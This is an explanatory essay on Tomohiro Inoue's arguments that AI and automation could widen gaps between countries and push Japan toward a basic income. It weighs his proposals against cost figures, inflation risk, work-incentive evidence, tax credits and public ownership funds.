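Inoue's split between economies keeps widening only if latecomers are shut out of the best technology or fail to use it. Suppose a second country starts level with the illustrative economy but switches ten years after this leader, growing at 2 per cent a year until then. If it can then use the leader's latest technology, it grows as fast as the leader, which stays about a third richer. If it has to repeat the leader's path from the beginning, the leader is 2.3 times as rich after 60 years and still pulling away.

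Governments can restrict other countries' access to AI. According to Binder, the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, also expect winner-takes-all dynamics to favour countries at the technological frontier. The faster the leader grows, the less time other countries have to catch up. At Binder's growth rate, a two-year head start means four times the production. He thinks it would also mean military superiority, because an automated economy could make weapons without workers. This gives some support to Inoue's prediction that stagnant countries will come under the power of rising ones.

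Ownership could divide countries even if production spread evenly. Foreign companies might build automated factories in a poor country and raise its GDP, but with hardly any wages to pay, they would send most of the income home. The host would keep taxes, rents and whatever its own investors earned. In the past, a poor country could at least offer foreign investors cheap labour, but full automation would take away that bargaining power.

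In his 2026 slides, Inoue still expects growth rates to separate in 2030, the date given in the book, but he expects general-purpose robots only later. 2030 is a more plausible date for AGI software than for the divergence, because a country with AGI but few robots would have automated only its cognitive work. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, that would make it less than a fifth richer.

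## What does Inoue want the state to do, and how was the book received?

When machines do the work, a country's income depends on owning the machines or being able to tax them. Its people live well only if some of that income reaches those who own nothing. Inoue wants the state to secure the income and make sure some of it reaches them. His talks, articles and other books show which measures he favours.

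### Keeping Japan from falling behind

Most of Inoue's advice on how Japan can catch up follows from his diagnosis of its decline. He wants more money for research, education and AGI, less paperwork for academics, and an end to deflation.

Some of the government's advisers now hold similar views to Inoue's on research. Yoshinobu Tsutsui, Toshihiro Nagahama and colleagues (2026), four members of the council that advises the prime minister on economic policy, set out their proposals in *我が国が世界有数の知的創造・イノベーション拠点となるために*. They want the government to protect basic research's share of the science budget and maintain universities' operating grants, whose cuts Inoue had criticised. In return, they expect universities to reform, merge or close. They also report that the government met the spending target in its last five-year science plan, but that combined public and private research spending will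 probably miss its target. Companies pay for most research in Japan, so more government spending cannot close the gap alone.

Inoue's macroeconomic advice has aged less well. Firms that expect weak sales have little reason to buy new software or train staff, so ending deflation should help Japan adopt AI. To end it, he proposed that the authorities create money and give it directly to the public, a policy known as "helicopter money", which is also the title of a book he published in 2016. But Japanese consumer prices began rising again in 2022, and a policy designed to raise spending is harder to justify when households are complaining about prices.

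In his 2026 slides, Inoue also urges companies to reorganise around AI and workers to get better at directing it. He breaks recruitment into eight steps, from writing the job advertisement to sending the offer, and shows how AI could handle most of them while a person gives instructions and makes the final decision. Yet he doubts that more than a handful of people could make a living by directing AI. Training may therefore help Japan compete without giving everybody a job.

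### Can the state keep control of the platform companies?

The publisher's summary of the second paperback volume emphasises the state's duties, so Inoue's answer to chapter 8's question is presumably that the state should have the central role, rather than the platform companies. It is less clear whether the state will be able to take that role.

Platform companies already have powers that resemble those of governments. The owner of an app store decides who may trade there and takes a share of each sale, like a tax. An AI company would gain another kind of power if the state came to depend on its models. A government that ran its tax office on a foreign company's AI, for example, would find it awkward to threaten that company with a new tax. RIETI's *Economics in the Age of AI* (2026) is a thought experiment about a fully automated society in which AI also supports, and partly automates,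 lawmaking, administration and the courts. In Inoue's pure mechanised economy, only production is automated.

However, states still control access to their markets, and app store companies comply with Japan's rules because they want Japanese customers. Since April 2025, Japan has made the largest app stores pay the consumption tax on foreign developers' sales to Japanese consumers through their stores. Since December 2025, it has also required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on their phones.

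Profits are harder to tax than sales, because a foreign company can often record them in another country. If Japan falls behind in AI, more of the profit will arise abroad and the government will have less to share out. Inoue's plans for redistribution therefore depend partly on whether his plans for catching up succeed.

### Why does the model lead to a basic income?

As the labour share approaches zero, people without shares, land or savings lose their livelihood, however much the economy produces. In his 2017 paper, Inoue proposes a basic income for workers who own no capital.

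In his 2021 essay, Inoue explained why existing welfare would not be enough. Officials decide who deserves Japan's public assistance, and he thinks the social security system already copes badly with long-term unemployment and the working poor. He expects that as AI spreads, so many people will qualify that officials will struggle to sort them. He concludes that the state should pay everyone. He had expected the public to accept this only around 2030, but thought the COVID-19 pandemic had brought this forward by ten years.

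The difficulty of sorting people who need support from those who don't depends on the state's income data as well as on the number of people involved. Shigeki Morinobu (2024), a tax specialist and former finance ministry official, points out in *ベーシックインカムと給付付き税額控除* that Britain's Universal Credit adjusts benefits using income data reported in real time. With such data, a state could support millions of people without also paying the rich. A stronger reason for paying everyone is that people wouldn't have to apply for the payment or lose it by finding a job.

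A basic income would also help to prevent the slump in demand that Inoue fears. In the slides he cites a similar 2026 scenario, featuring "ghost GDP", by the financial research firm Citrini Research. His growth model cannot produce such a slump because its equations turn all saving into investment, so all output is bought, even if the buyers are machine owners ordering more machines. A slump requires the further assumption that owners spend and invest too little of what they receive.

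Companies might nevertheless bring one about. The RIETI column discusses a 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas on how job cuts could hurt the firms that make them. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings in wages, while most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm therefore has a reason to replace its staff, even if all of them would do better by keeping theirs.

### What would ¥70,000 a month cost?

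Inoue's usual example is ¥70,000 a month per person, or ¥210,000 for a family of three. The amount for one person is close to Japan's full basic state pension, which was about ¥69,000 a month in fiscal 2025.

Japan had 124.0 million people in 2024, according to a 2026 Cabinet Office presentation. Paying each person ¥840,000 a year would have a gross cost of about ¥104 trillion. That is roughly a sixth of Japan's GDP and not far below the central government's initial budget for fiscal 2026, about ¥122 trillion.

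The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay part of their basic income back in tax. Suppose a country has two inhabitants, one earning ¥1.72 million a year and the other ¥5 million, and a 25 per cent tax on earnings pays for the scheme. The first pays ¥430,000 in tax and receives ¥840,000 in basic income, a gain of ¥410,000. The second pays ¥1.25 million and receives ¥840,000, a loss of ¥410,000. The gross cost is ¥1.68 million, but the net cost is only the ¥410,000 that moves from the second person to the first.

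The tax rate still matters, even when the net cost is small. To raise ¥104 trillion at 25 per cent, Japan would have to tax about ¥417 trillion of income, close to two-thirds of GDP. Wages are only about half of GDP, so the tax would have to cover income from capital too, and more of it as wages disappeared. People would pay this tax on top of their existing taxes.

Cutting other benefits would lower the cost further but could defeat the purpose, because a basic income's effect on the poor depends as much on what it replaces as on its size. In 2020 Heizo Takenaka, an economist and former minister, proposed the same ¥70,000 and said it would make pensions and public assistance unnecessary. Many pensioners would have gained almost nothing, and someone who relied on public assistance for both rent and food could have lost a lot.

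Growth would eventually make the payment affordable. In the earlier numerical illustration of the AK model, output is 5.6 times as large after 30 years. A payment of ¥70,000 a month in today's money would then cost about 3 per cent of GDP. If the payment instead grew in line with output, it would be about ¥390,000 a month and still take a sixth of GDP. The early years would be the difficult ones, when AI has begun to displace office workers but robots have not yet made the country much richer.

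### Could the state create the money?

Inoue has proposed a basic income in two layers, with a fixed part paid from taxes and a variable part paid from newly created money. The authorities would raise the variable part in a slump and cut it when inflation became a risk. In 2018 the book site 本がすき。 ran articles based on his *AI時代の新・ベーシックインカム論* ("A New Theory of Basic Income for the AI Age"), including one about moving from a monetary system centred on banks to one centred on citizens. Banks now create most money when they make loans. In a citizen-centred system, new money would go directly to the public as payments.

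The obvious objection is inflation. When Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" in April 2026, he argued that prices would not rise, because AI and robots would make output grow far more than the money supply. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down but rejects Musk's conclusion.

If Japan's output grew by 4.3 per cent in a year, the starting rate in the same illustration, the country would produce about ¥27 trillion more than the year before, only about a quarter of the cost of the basic income. Newly created money could safely fund the whole basic income only if the economy had a great deal of unused capacity, as in a deep slump. Even then, rents could rise in cities where builders cannot easily add homes.

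Inoue's two layers are a sensible answer to this problem in theory, but a government would have to cut people's payments just as prices were rising. Few governments would want to do that before an election.

### Would people stop working?

Morinobu names the effect on work and the question of funding as the two obstacles to a basic income. Semafor reported in April 2026 that critics also point to trials that did not work as intended. In one large American trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. That is a small reduction, but people might respond differently to a payment they expected to last for life, and the trial did not include the taxes needed to fund a national scheme.

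Inoue's reply is partly moral. In 2018 he argued that people in Japan are far more likely than people in other rich countries to think the government should not help the poor, because they blame poverty on laziness. In the 2026 slides he describes a "post-labour society", in which some people still work but others may build their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children or play. He writes that people have value because they are alive, not because they are useful.

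This answers those who think idleness is wrong, but not an employer who cannot find enough builders or care workers. While Japan still needs people for such jobs, it loses useful work whenever they cut their hours, though in a pure mechanised economy it would lose almost none. The objection is therefore serious for a basic income introduced now, but it weakens as machines take over the work.

The main alternative in Japan is a refundable tax credit. An ordinary tax credit reduces the tax a person owes, and a refundable one also pays out whatever is left over. Somebody with a credit of ¥100,000 who owes ¥40,000 in tax would pay nothing and receive ¥60,000. Morinobu prefers credits that go only to people in work, because such credits reward earning. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, promised that month to begin designing a refundable credit. In June 2026 Eiji Hara and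 a colleague at the consultancy 政策工房 proposed, in *給付付き税額控除を核とした応急的な再分配制度改革の提案*, a quick version aimed at people struggling with high prices. It would use existing tax returns and employers' year-end tax adjustments.

This kind of credit suits Japan in 2026, where most adults who want a job can find one. But if Inoue is right about AI, a credit tied to work would not help the people who need it most, because they would have no jobs.

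The Finance Ministry's magazine, ファイナンス (2026), carried a more optimistic view of jobs in its June issue. It says AI takes over some of the tasks in a job and assists with others, so some occupations shrink while new ones appear. It calls for a more flexible labour market in which people keep learning through longer careers. Inoue also divides jobs into tasks. In his slides, a shop assistant works the till, checks for missing stock and checks deliveries, and a self-checkout replaces only the till work. But he adds that the shop may then need fewer assistants, even though the occupation survives.

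Past employment figures support the optimists. According to the Cabinet Office presentation, employment in farming, fishing and forestry fell from 15.4 million in 1955 to 1.9 million in 2024, while employment in services rose from 15.6 million to 50.6 million. Inoue accepts that new occupations will keep appearing, but he thinks telling an unemployed person to become a YouTuber is no answer, because most creative work pays so little. The figures also can't settle whether the optimists are right, since AGI could take the new jobs too.

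### Sharing the machines instead of the money

A state could also give people a share of the capital itself. In *AIが生む富を誰が受け取るのか*, Akihiko Yasui (2026) of Mizuho Research describes an American debate over whether to tax the gains from AI or share ownership of capital. Personal income tax supplied slightly more than half of the American government's tax revenue in 2025, so mass unemployment would shrink revenue just as more people needed support.

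Shared ownership avoids this problem because the public's income would rise with the machines' profits. In a newsletter criticising Musk's and Sam Altman's ideas about basic income, Nicolle Weeks cites Norway's oil fund as a model. The fund publishes its holdings, is accountable to voters and spends part of its value on public services each year. It is a useful precedent for public ownership, although it does not pay citizens directly.

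Building a large enough fund would take a long time. If Japan spent 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, it would need about ¥3,500 trillion, more than five times its GDP, to pay everyone ¥70,000 a month. Its public pension fund, one of the largest in the world, held about ¥250 trillion in March 2025. Spending 3 per cent of that would give each person only about ¥5,000 a month, and the money is already set aside for pensions. Shared ownership is therefore a better plan for the mechanised future than for the first wave of job losses, and Japan would have to start buying well before the machines became very profitable. But a fund could invest in foreign AI companies, which would give Japanese people some of the gains even if Japan fell behind.

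### Reception

There is little evidence of what critics thought of the book, and no signed review or academic study stands out. The publisher still saw a market for it three years later, when it issued a two-volume paperback, but that is weak evidence of whether readers agreed with Inoue. A ministry published his 2026 slides, which shows that officials have remained interested in his ideas.
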